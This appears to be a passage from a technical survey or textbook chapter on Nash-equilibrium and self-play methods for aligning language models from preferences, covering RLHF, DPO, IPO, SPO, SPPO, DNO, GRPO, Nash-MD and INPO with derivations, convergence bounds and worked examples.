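Standard RLHF doesn't name an opponent, but its comparisons supply one. Suppose both responses in every pair come independently from a policy μ. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward r means maximising the average of P(y ≻ y′) log σ( r(y) − r(y′) ). Munos and colleagues show that the derivative with respect to one response's reward, r(z), is proportional to

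μ(z) × [ P(z ≻ μ) − P_BT(z ≻ μ) ],

where P_BT(z ≻ μ) is the win rate that the fitted model predicts. At the optimum every derivative is zero. The predicted and true win rates against μ are therefore equal for every response that μ can produce.

The predicted win rate rises with r(z), so the response with the highest reward also beats μ most often. Unpenalised RLHF therefore finds the best response to the policy that produced its data, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

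In the earlier example without a cycle, the fitted model overrates B's chances against A by 16 percentage points. It underrates B's chances against C by the same amount, predicting 79% instead of 95%, so it correctly predicts B's average against a uniform opponent.

The result does not hold for training with a KL penalty, as the worked examples showed, and it covers only responses generated by μ. For other responses the reward model extrapolates, and training may well favour those that the model overrates.

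The rewards also depend on the policy that generated the responses being compared. Munos and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model gets the preference probability wrong for even one pair, some other data policy over the same responses leads to different rewards. A developer who refits the reward model on fresh comparisons from an improved policy therefore changes the opponent, perhaps without noticing. An ideal preference model would stay the same, since P(y ≻ y′) does not depend on how the pair was chosen.

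### Why optimise a win rate at all

Zhang and Ranganath make the strongest case for optimising a win rate. They set two conditions for any measure of a model's quality that is based on preference data alone. For a single response compared with a single alternative, the measure must rise with the probability that judges prefer the response. It must also average over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses in proportion to how often they occur.

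They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, counting as win rates those that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. Under the Bradley–Terry model, average reward qualifies because it equals a win rate of this kind, with log-odds as the function, plus a constant. Accuracy at ranking stored pairs does not qualify, because it ignores how often the model would write those responses.

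A win-rate objective has a practical advantage over the DPO and IPO losses. Ignoring the penalty, improving the objective always improves the win rate. DPO and IPO are designed to reach the right policy, but during training a lower loss can come with a lower win rate.

The argument supports using win rates but gives no reason to fix the opponent, because it takes the opponent as given. Zhang and Ranganath count the preference game as a form of win-rate optimisation too. The averaging condition also rules out worst-case measures, such as exploitability, from the start. In a balanced cycle, an even mixture of A, B and C has a better worst case than any of the three alone, so its worst case is not the average of theirs. Someone who cares about the strongest opponent therefore has no reason to accept the condition.

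The theoretical advantage is also hard to achieve in practice. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, the amount by which training reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did.

### How these methods fail

**Dependence on the opponent.** The best response to μ can depend on how often μ writes poor responses, as in the worked examples. The typical sign of this dependence is that the policy's win rate keeps rising against μ but stalls or falls against other models, such as earlier checkpoints. Another test takes less compute and uses a stored set of μ's responses. If giving some of them more weight changes which of the policy's responses scores highest, the target depends heavily on μ.

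Once the policy beats μ nearly every time, the win rate against μ barely separates good responses from better ones. For example, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and μ's responses all score 0, two responses that score 4 and 6 beat μ with probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, a difference of 0.016. In a direct comparison, however, the higher-scoring response beats the other with a probability of 0.88.

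At τ = 0.1, the closed form multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by only 1.17, relative to the reference policy. Against an opponent whose responses score 4, the win rates would be 0.50 and 0.88, and the factor would be about 45. Noise also makes the difference in win rates against μ hard to detect. With yes-or-no verdicts, separating the responses by two standard errors takes over 300 comparisons of each with μ, but only a handful of direct comparisons between them.

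When the policy's win rate against μ is in the high nineties and preference scores hardly vary across its samples, the KL penalty and errors in the preference model largely determine the updates. A policy can then beat μ almost every time and still be much worse than another policy. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, the policy trained against the starting model beat it 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with an RLHF policy, though the two policies were trained with different judges.

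The two candidates' log-odds differ by 2 against any opponent, so log-odds do not flatten in this way. But a reward model still has to learn that difference from data, and comparisons with a much weaker response provide little information about it.

Offline training on a stored data set constrains the policy only on the responses in that data set. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, where the reference policy is uniform and the data come from a policy μ that produces only A and B. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and τ = 0.1, minimising the IPO loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at about 7.4 but does not constrain C's probability. The policies (0.88, 0.12, 0) and (0.088, 0.012, 0.9) therefore have exactly the same loss. If C loses every comparison, the first policy wins 58% of comparisons with μ and the second wins 6%.

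DPO can even favour responses that the reference policy never produces. Zeng and colleagues describe a reference policy that splits its probability between responses A and B, and a data set with one comparison, which A wins. Any policy that never produces B minimises the DPO loss, including one that nearly always produces a third response, C. RLHF rules this out because its KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference policy never produces.

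If the log-probabilities of winners and losers fall together, training may be going wrong. In the earlier IPO example, lowering both from −57 and −59 to −77 and −79 leaves h at 4 and the loss at 1, so the loss curve would not show that the lost probability had gone to other responses. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by their win rate on newly generated responses.

### Replacing the opponent

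The common remedy is to train in rounds. After each round, the latest policy becomes the new μ, and the judge compares new responses from it. These responses are again close in quality, so the comparisons capture differences between good responses, and the data covers what the policy currently produces.

This also changes the problem, because each response's score P(y ≻ μ) now varies from round to round. If the rounds converge under a KL penalty to the original reference, they converge to a policy that is a best response to itself, which is the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues use this in online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to responses from the current policy.

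But when preferences form a cycle, unpenalised rounds can circle indefinitely instead of settling, like the series of releases described earlier. A developer who checks only the latest win rate will still see progress in every round. If preferences instead fit a score, every opponent leads to the same unpenalised target, so replacing μ only makes the training signal clearer.

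## Self-play and the problem of cycling

In self-play, the developer replaces the opponent after every round, so the policy trains against itself. In the simplest version, each new policy is a best response to the last. In the first worked cycle, the policy goes from always giving A to always giving C, then B, then A again, like the series of releases described earlier.

Averaging these policies doesn't fix the problem. Each response gets equal time, so the average policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas the equilibrium is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Response A beats the average policy 53% of the time.

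### Smaller steps spiral outwards

An obvious remedy is to move only part of the way towards the best response:

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π) ),

where η is the step size. This is a mirror descent update, which learning theorists also call Hedge or multiplicative weights. The new policy maximises its win rate against the current policy minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the current policy.

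Let π* be an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, and let Z = Σ π(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π) ) be the normalising constant. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* gives

KL(π*, π_new) − KL(π*, π) = log Z − η P(π* ≻ π).

Every response ties with π*, so P(π* ≻ π) = 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Z ≥ η P(π ≻ π) = η/2. The right-hand side is therefore never negative. If π also gives every response some probability, the right-hand side is zero only when π is already an equilibrium. Otherwise each step takes the policy further from π*. When η is small, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

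Starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) with η = 10, the updates go as follows:

| Step | Policy | KL(π*, π) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.49, 0.06) | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.03, 0.04) | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.81, 0.00, 0.19) | 1.12 | 0.08 |
| 8 | (0.18, 0.00, 0.82) | 1.43 | 0.13 |

The policy still goes from A to C and then towards B, only more gradually.

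The argument for cycling assumes that the equilibrium gives every response positive probability. If π* is a Condorcet winner, P(π* ≻ π) is above one half for every other policy π. The update then pulls the policy towards π* by an amount proportional to η, which outweighs the outward drift of order η² when η is small enough. Cycling is therefore a problem only when the equilibrium is mixed, which is also when learning the equilibrium has the greatest advantage over optimising against a fixed opponent.

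### Why the average still converges

The same identity holds with any rival policy ν in place of π*. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, log Z exceeds η/2 by at most η²/8, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. Summing over T rounds and dividing by ηT gives

P(ν ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(ν, π₁) / (ηT) + η/8,

where π₁ is the starting policy and π̄ is the average of the T policies. The left side involves only the average because win rates are linear. With the best choice of η, the right side becomes √( KL(ν, π₁) / (2T) ). For three responses and a uniform start, KL(ν, π₁) is at most log 3, so about 5,500 rounds guarantee an exploitability of 0.01.

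The average of the policies can be good much sooner. In the run above, the nine policies from step 0 to step 8 average to about (0.59, 0.14, 0.27), which has an exploitability of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the last policy. Theorists call this average-iterate convergence, as opposed to last-iterate convergence, where the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

This result is an instance of a general link between games and regret. A learner's regret is the total amount by which the best single choice in hindsight would have outscored the choices actually made. A policy always scores one half against itself, so in self-play the exploitability of the average policy is exactly the regret divided by T. It therefore goes to zero under any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T, and Hedge's regret grows as √T. Optimistic Hedge makes a small change to Hedge, replacing the latest score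 with twice the latest score minus the one before. Ha (2026) proved in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that, with a small enough constant step, the regret of Optimistic Hedge stays bounded, so the exploitability of the average policy shrinks as 1/T. The proof gives no explicit value for the bound.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is an older method whose average policy converges. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier policies, not just the latest. In the worked cycle, it starts by choosing A once, C twice and B twice, and its average approaches (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

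The number of rounds can be large for a language model. It takes 1,000 rounds to bring the guarantee down to 0.05 against a rival with a KL divergence of 5 from the starting model, and 12,000 against a rival that always gives one particular response to which the starting model assigns a log-probability of −60. These are worst-case figures, so training may need fewer rounds.

Sampling from the average policy means picking one of the T policies at random and letting it write the whole response, so the developer has to keep them all. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies take up 14 terabytes. Averaging the models' next-word probabilities as they write is not equivalent. If one model answers yes with a reason and another answers no with a different reason, the blend can answer yes and then give the reason for no. Averaging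 the parameters isn't equivalent either, although Munos and colleagues use a moving average of past parameters as the opponent in Nash-EMA, a method inspired by fictitious play. A developer could also train a new model to imitate samples from all the saved ones, but this requires another training run and introduces some imitation error.

### SPO: the win rate as a reward

Game solvers usually train two players against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that preference games need only one. Because the preference game is symmetric, two copies of a learning rule that start from the same policy face the same losses and make the same updates, so they stay identical. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), therefore trains a single policy. It draws several samples from the policy, compares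 them, and rewards each sample by the share of the others it beats. On average this reward is P(y ≻ π), and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

The idealised version uses Hedge to update the policy. The theorem bounds the average policy's distance from equilibrium at twice the average regret when preferences run from −1 to +1. Convergence is faster, of order 1/T apart from logarithmic factors, if one policy beats all the others by a clear margin and the others are more closely matched. These guarantees assume that the algorithm can set a policy's probabilities directly. The practical version uses a neural network and keeps the policy that does best on validation data, so the theorem doesn't cover the final policy.

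Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a method based on a reward model usually settled on one option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved around a plane. Each final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. During training the robot swept out full circles, which matches the equilibrium on average. This is also consistent with cycling, because the policy favoured only part of the circle at any one time.

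Not having a reward model is a disadvantage when judgements are noisy. With some preferences flipped at random, SPO matched the reward-model method on some robot tasks but did noticeably worse on others, because it had no fitted model to average out the errors.

The robot experiments saved comparisons by scoring each new sample against a queue of recent ones. That doesn't work for language models because responses to different prompts aren't comparable. Instead, the policy has to generate several responses to each prompt.

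### SPPO: fitting each response to its win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used the same name for a different method, abbreviated SPPO. It starts from the same update but turns each round into a regression. The logarithm of the update is

log( π_new(y) / π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. SPPO samples K responses per prompt from π_t, estimates each one's win rate against the whole sample, and minimises the average of

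[ log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η ( P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) ]².

The log-probability of a response that wins 80% of its comparisons should rise by 0.3η, and that of a response that wins half should not change.

The loss uses η/2 in place of log Z. This is too low unless all win rates are equal, by the Jensen argument above. Suppose a judge ranks responses strictly and the policy rarely repeats itself, so that win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then log Z is 0.54 at η = 1, close to the 0.5 used in SPPO, but 7.7 at η = 10, where SPPO uses 5. Because the constant is too low, the target probabilities sum to more than one, so the policy cannot match them all and training can only find a compromise. Wu and colleagues note that the best constant depends on the preferences.

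Fitting responses individually does avoid one failure of IPO. In the earlier IPO example, the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser could both fall by 20 without changing the loss. With a single winner and loser, the SPPO loss is

[ log( π(y_w) / π_t(y_w) ) − η/2 ]² + [ log( π(y_l) / π_t(y_l) ) + η/2 ]².

With η = 10 and π_t equal to the reference policy, the same fall raises this loss from 20 to 740.

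The theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by a constant times 1/√T. It assumes that every round solves the regression exactly, with the true log Z and exact win rates. It doesn't cover the version that replaces log Z with η/2, or the final policy, which is the one a developer would normally release.

*S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the margin P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 as uncalibrated and adjusts it by how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning. The margin rule for cycles of three implies that changing margins can also move the equilibrium.

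### DNO: fitting differences between win rates

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, removed log Z by comparing responses in pairs, as IPO does. For responses y and y′, write

h_t = log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_t(y′) ).

The Hedge update requires h_t = η ( P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ). Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) gets there with a cross-entropy loss:

−z log σ(h_t/η) − (1 − z) log( 1 − σ(h_t/η) ), where z = σ( P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ).

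If y wins 60% of comparisons with π_t and y′ wins 40%, then z = 0.55, and the loss is lowest at h_t = 0.2η. The target does not depend on where the pair came from, so the training data can include responses from a stronger model.

The main theorem covers a single round. The squared distance between the trained policy and the exact update shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. It is also multiplied by a factor that is small when the pairs cover the responses both policies tend to produce. For convergence over many rounds, Rosset and colleagues rely on Swamy and colleagues' result about the average policy, although they call deploying that average unrealistic. They expect each round's error to add to the bound in that result.

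Their answer is that the policies improve monotonically. An exact update has a win rate against its predecessor of at least

1/2 + KL(π_new, π_t) / η,

so a developer can keep the best policy on validation data. The inequality is correct, but it compares only neighbouring policies. Every policy in the run tabulated above also beats the one before it, yet the run moves steadily away from the equilibrium. Validation helps only if the opponents used for it would expose the weakness.

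The practical version of DNO differs further from the theory. It ranks sampled responses by how many others they beat, keeps pairs with a large gap, and applies the DPO loss with π_t as the reference. Win rates differ by at most one, so z is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but the DPO loss treats it as 1. Rosset and colleagues justify treating z as 1 by rescaling the win rates and choosing pairs with large margins. But when verdicts are unanimous, the DPO loss keeps pushing the ratio up without limit, as noted earlier, whereas the original loss has its minimum at a finite ratio.

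### Online IPO: self-play with a fixed reference

SPO, SPPO and DNO aim at the unpenalised equilibrium and limit how far each step moves from the latest policy. Online IPO keeps π_ref fixed and aims at the regularised equilibrium. It applies the IPO loss to responses from the current policy. The gradient calculation treats these responses as fixed data, even though changing π would change them.

To see what the updates do, let

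d(y) = P(y ≻ π) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

By the earlier derivation of IPO, the loss equals the average of [ d(y) − d(y′) ]² / τ² plus a constant. If d is the same for every response, the gradient is zero, and rearranging that condition gives the equation for the regularised equilibrium. If d varies between responses, the expected step is a positive multiple of the average of ∇ log π(y) d(y), because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero. This is the policy gradient for the penalised win rate, with the current policy as its own opponent. Calandriello and colleagues proved this equivalence, so an algorithm designed for a fixed data set becomes regularised self-play when the policy generates its own data.

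Tiapkin and colleagues add that the equivalence holds for individual samples as well as on average, apart from scaling and clipping. Online IPO matches a policy gradient that samples responses in pairs and uses each as the baseline for the other. Using both responses can make the gradient less noisy, but Calandriello and colleagues prove this only under a condition on the policy and the preferences.

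A point where the gradient is zero is not necessarily one that training reaches. For small steps on the probabilities themselves, KL(π*, π) changes by about

(η²/2) × variance of d(y) − ητ [ KL(π*, π) + KL(π, π*) ],

where π* is now the regularised equilibrium. The first term is the outward drift from before and the second is an inward pull from the penalty. When η is small compared with τ, the pull wins and the final policy itself converges. With a weak penalty the steps have to be very small. Neural networks need further assumptions, under which Tiapkin and colleagues have proved convergence.

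### Why online DPO does not do the same

Letting the current policy generate the data for DPO does not, in general, lead to this equilibrium. For each pair, DPO tries to match σ(τh) to the preference probability itself, whereas at the regularised equilibrium τh equals the difference between the two responses' win rates. Calandriello and colleagues show that the equilibrium π* is a stationary point of online DPO only if, for every response y,

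P(y ≻ π*) = Σ π*(y′) σ( P(y ≻ π*) − P(y′ ≻ π*) ), summed over all responses y′.

With two responses, this happens only if judges are evenly split. If 70% prefer A, the win rates differ by 0.2 and σ(0.2) is 0.55, so DPO keeps increasing h until σ(τh) = 0.7. At τ = 0.1 with an evenly split reference, the equilibrium makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, while online DPO makes it about 4,800 times as likely.

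The condition does hold in a balanced cycle with a uniform reference, where every win rate is one half. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. That solution is a sensible target, but it is not the equilibrium of the game played for win rates.

Developers often run DPO in rounds. Wu and colleagues say that this iterated DPO has no provable guarantee of reaching the unpenalised equilibrium, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that it might get there on average if each batch is fresh and updates are frequent. There is reason to expect it to come close, because a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their win rates against the policy that generated its data, so frequent refitting approximates SPO's reward. However, the fitted rewards are not proportional to the win rates, so the regret bound above doesn't apply.

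### More opponents and larger groups

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends two-player self-play to n players. Its loss fits the policy's log-ratios to preference margins across all opponents, and the update raises the probability of responses with a higher average advantage over those opponents.

How much this adds depends on the opponents. Because win rates are linear, a response's average win rate against several policies equals its win rate against their mixture. If the opponents are past versions of the policy, the method therefore resembles fictitious play with a limited memory, which could dampen cycling but requires storing a few models. The convergence claim is again about averages, because it concerns the joint distribution of play over the whole run. In general games with more than two players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker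 notion in which the players' choices may depend on one another. In the special case where payoffs are averages of pairwise constant-sum contests, each player's average policy does approach a Nash equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning with groups of samples has led back to something close to SPO. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples G responses to a prompt, gives each a reward R, and replaces the reward with

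(R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses pairwise preferences in this set-up. If R is the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats, the group mean of R is always one half and the reward is the same as SPO's.

Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the behaviour near equilibrium. A group with win rates of 0.90, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10 gets normalised rewards of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, exactly the same as a group with win rates of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. Near an unpenalised mixed equilibrium all win rates approach one half, so the rewards should shrink towards zero, but normalisation prevents this and amplifies the judge's noise.

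GRPO also has a KL penalty towards π_ref, with weight τ. For large groups, and ignoring clipping, normalising the win rates has the same effect at a stationary point as multiplying τ by their standard deviation. Prompts with nearly tied responses therefore get a weaker penalty than prompts with clear winners. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps τ the same for every prompt.

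## Nash-MD and other methods anchored to a reference policy

Plain self-play cycles around a mixed equilibrium partly because its updates give every past round equal weight. After T rounds, a response's log(π/π₁) equals η times the sum of its win rates in all rounds, plus a constant. A win against a policy from an early round therefore counts as much as a win in the latest round, and the differences in log(π/π₁) between responses can grow without limit.

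A pull towards π_ref shrinks the running sum of win rates before each round adds to it. If every update multiplies log(π/π_ref) by 1 − ητ and then adds η times the latest win rates, a result from k rounds ago has a weight of η(1 − ητ)^k. These weights sum to at most 1/τ, so a policy that starts at π_ref can never change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). With suitable step sizes the policy converges, so a developer can release the final policy instead of storing the policies from every round.

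Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which is generally not the equilibrium of the original game. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this bias unavoidable for methods that rely on regularisation.

### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent) along with NLHF itself. Each round starts by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy π and the reference policy:

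m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).

A geometric mixture averages the two policies' log-probabilities, so a response that either policy almost never gives is also rare in the mixture. An ordinary half-and-half mixture would give such a response about half the probability it has under the other policy.

The round then takes a mirror-descent step from m, using win rates against m:

π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ m) ).

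The new policy maximises η P(π ≻ m) − KL(π, m), where m is the mixture. Nash-MD is also a form of self-play, since m is both the opponent and the starting point of the step.

Munos and colleagues set η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, counting from zero. The reference policy's weight in the mixture, ητ, is then 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, falling towards zero.

### Two steps on the worked cycle

For the earlier cycle, with π_ref = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.44, 0.40, 0.16), and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.148.

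In round 0, η = 10 and the mixture is π_ref, so the new policy is (0.45, 0.49, 0.06), the best response to π_ref computed earlier. KL(π*, π) falls to 0.067.

In round 1, η = 6.67 and the reference has a weight of 2/3. For A, the mixture formula gives 0.447^(1/3) × 0.2^(2/3) ≈ 0.261. The same calculation gives 0.562 for B and 0.134 for C, and normalising gives m = (0.27, 0.59, 0.14). The win rates against this mixture are 0.603, 0.473 and 0.410. Multiplying them by η and exponentiating gives factors in the ratio 3.63 : 1.53 : 1, and the new policy is (0.49, 0.44, 0.07). The distance is now 0.050.

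A third step gives (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and a distance of 0.037. Plain self-play with η = 10 has the same starting point and first step, but by its third step it outputs A 94% of the time.

### Why every round makes progress

Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π*, π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + 2η²,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. To see why, consider how forming the mixture changes the distance. Let Z be the constant that normalises m. Taking logarithms of the mixture formula and averaging over π* gives

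KL(π*, m) = (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + ητ KL(π*, π_ref) + log Z.

The identity holds for any policy in place of π*. With m itself, the left side is zero, which shows that log Z is at most −ητ KL(m, π_ref). So

KL(π*, m) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + ητ [ KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(m, π_ref) ].

The mirror-descent step then gives, as in the analysis of self-play,

KL(π*, π_new) = KL(π*, m) − η P(π* ≻ m) + log Σ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ m) ).

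Because m plays itself, P(y ≻ m) averages one half under m, and the last term is at most η/2 + 2η². Combining the two results leaves

KL(π*, π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π) + η [ 1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m) ] + 2η².

The KL terms and the win rate together form the regularised payoff P_τ. No opponent beats π* in the regularised game, so P_τ(π* ≻ m) is at least one half. The bracket is therefore never positive, and the inequality follows.

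With a constant step size, the inequality stops guaranteeing progress once the distance reaches 2η/τ, so η has to shrink. Under the schedule above, round 0 has ητ = 1, which removes the old distance completely and leaves at most 2/τ². Suppose that the distance at the start of round t is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)). After the round it is at most

t/(t + 2) × 8/(τ²(t + 1)) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²) ≤ 8/(τ²(t + 2)),

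which is the same bound for round t + 1. After T rounds, therefore,

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

### What the bound is worth

Munos and colleagues trained with τ = 0.008, which makes the bound 125,000/(T + 1). Their experiments used 10,000 training steps, and after that many exact steps the bound is about 12.5. A policy would satisfy it even if it followed the equilibrium only four times in a million and did something unrelated the rest of the time.

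The bound is even weaker early on. Since π* cannot win more than 100% of comparisons with π_ref, the guarantee given earlier implies that KL(π*, π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ), or 62.5, before any training. The bound takes 2,000 steps to improve on 62.5.

Part of the problem is a loose constant. Applying Hoeffding's lemma, as in the earlier self-play analysis, replaces 2η² with η²/8 in the proof and reduces the final bound to 1/(2τ²(T + 1)). After 10,000 steps this bound is 0.78, which still allows a policy that follows the equilibrium less than half the time.

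Convergence can be much faster than either bound implies. In the worked cycle, the published bound after two rounds is 267, but the actual distance is 0.050. A larger τ also lowers the bound, which depends on τ². At τ = 0.1 the published bound after 10,000 steps is 0.08, but the equilibrium is then closer to the reference policy and may be easier to beat for an opponent far from that policy. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the last policy converges than for deciding how long to train.

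### Playing the current policy instead

A natural variant keeps the mixture as the starting point but measures win rates against the current policy:

π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π) ).

This is ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game. The developer only has to sample from the current policy, which is simpler and faster than sampling from a mixture.

In the worked cycle, the first step is the same as for Nash-MD because the current policy, the mixture and the reference are identical at that point. The second step gives (0.53, 0.37, 0.10), which is 0.024 from the equilibrium, about half the distance for Nash-MD. One example doesn't show which method is faster in general, but it does show that a method can make progress without playing against the mixture.

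For any constant η, the regularised equilibrium is a fixed point of this variant, because at the equilibrium the win rates exactly offset the pull towards π_ref. It is generally not a fixed point of Nash-MD, since the mixture differs from the equilibrium unless ητ is zero.

Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), introduced by Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, applies this update to whole conversations. It needs only a judgement about which of two finished conversations is better. A reply that looks poor in isolation, such as asking for more details before answering, can then get credit for leading to a better outcome.

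MTPO scores each possible reply by the probability that the finished conversation will beat one produced by the current policy, minus the KL penalties along the way. It then takes a mirror-descent step at every turn. This works because the KL divergence between two policies' conversations is the sum of their expected divergences at each turn, so local improvements add up. For conversations of H turns, Shani and colleagues prove that

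KL(π*, π_t) ≤ 32HQ² / (τ²(t + 1)),

where Q is a limit on the size of the scores. They bound Q by the larger of 1 and 4τH log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to anything. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. With one turn, τ = 0.008 and a log-probability of −1,000 for the rarest response, Q could be 32, and the bound would be about 4,000 times Nash-MD's. Munos and colleagues present their own bound's independence from p_min as an advantage of playing the mixture.

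**INPO.** The dependence on p_min is avoidable for single responses, as the analysis of iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) helps to show. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the same update and assume that log(π/π_ref) stays between −B and B for every response. The last policy then satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of Bτ and 1.

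If the updates are exact and start at π_ref, probability ratios change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), so B is at most 1/τ. This makes C = 1, and the bound doesn't depend on the rarest response. The rate is the same as Nash-MD's, with a constant four times larger. Zhang and colleagues also bound the average policy's duality gap by a multiple of 1/√T.

INPO's practical contribution is a loss that carries out the update without estimating any response's win rate. In this notation, where η is the step size (the paper uses η for its inverse), let

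h(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − ητ log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) − (1 − ητ) log( π_t(y) / π_t(y′) ).

The judge compares two responses sampled from the current policy π_t, and the loss for winner y_w and loser y_l is

( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )².

This is the IPO loss with the geometric mixture in place of the reference policy and η in place of 1/τ. The mixture's normalising constant cancels because the loss uses only ratios, so training never has to sample from the mixture. IPO's argument for replacing win rates with single verdicts also applies here. If the two responses came from the mixture instead of π_t, minimising the same loss would give the Nash-MD update.

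In the earlier IPO example, the winner's log-probability was 2 below the loser's under the reference and 2 above it under the policy in training. With that policy as π_t, τ = 0.1 and η = 5, the mixture gives the two responses equal probability. INPO's loss is lowest when the winner's log-probability is 2.5 above the loser's, a small move from 2, whereas IPO's target is 3. INPO keeps each round's move small, and π_ref limits how far the policy can move over many rounds. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* extends the same update to several opponents.

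A bound of order 1/T may be pessimistic for mirror descent. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that with a well-chosen constant step size, the policy approaches the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast. The rate depends on how closely the payoff for a pair of responses can be approximated by a sum of two terms, one for each response. When the payoff is the win rate, the approximation is exact if margins add up, which is also the condition under which every opponent leads to the same penalised policy. In that case, a single step with ητ = 1 reaches the equilibrium. However, the right step size depends on the approximation error, which is hard to compute when there are many possible responses.

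Koriyama and Liang also study repeated best responses starting from π_ref. When the error is small relative to τ, the first best response is close to an RLHF solution in which each response's reward is its average preference over the reference policy. The second round captures the main effect of non-additive preferences, so two rounds may achieve most of the benefit. This does not apply to the worked cycle at τ = 0.1, which is too far from additive. There, the second round gives A a probability of 0.56, compared with 0.44 at equilibrium.

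### The mixture weight as a dial

Language-model versions of Nash-MD usually treat the weight on the reference policy as a separate setting, β, and keep it constant:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) × π_ref(y)^β.

At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, so training is self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always π_ref, and training finds the best response to it. For values in between, the opponent improves along with the policy but lags behind it.

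Calandriello and colleagues worked out where training stops for a given β. Their algorithm IPO-MD applies the online IPO loss to pairs of responses drawn from the mixture. It has the same fixed point as the gradient version of Nash-MD, a policy π_β that is a best response to its own mixture:

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ m) / τ ).

Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β turns the left side into the mixture:

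m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − β) P(y ≻ m) / τ ).

This is the equilibrium equation with τ/(1 − β) in place of τ. So for β below 1, the mixture is the regularised equilibrium of a game with a heavier KL penalty, and the trained policy π_β is a best response to that equilibrium under the original penalty. For the worked cycle with τ = 0.1, the fixed points are:

| β | Trained policy π_β | Mixture m | τ/(1 − β) | Strongest opponent's win rate against π_β |
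|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.44, 0.40, 0.16) | (0.44, 0.40, 0.16) | 0.100 | 56.4% |
| 0.125 | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | 0.114 | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | (0.49, 0.41, 0.10) | (0.33, 0.52, 0.15) | 0.200 | 57.3% |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.49, 0.06) | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | infinite | 59.3% |

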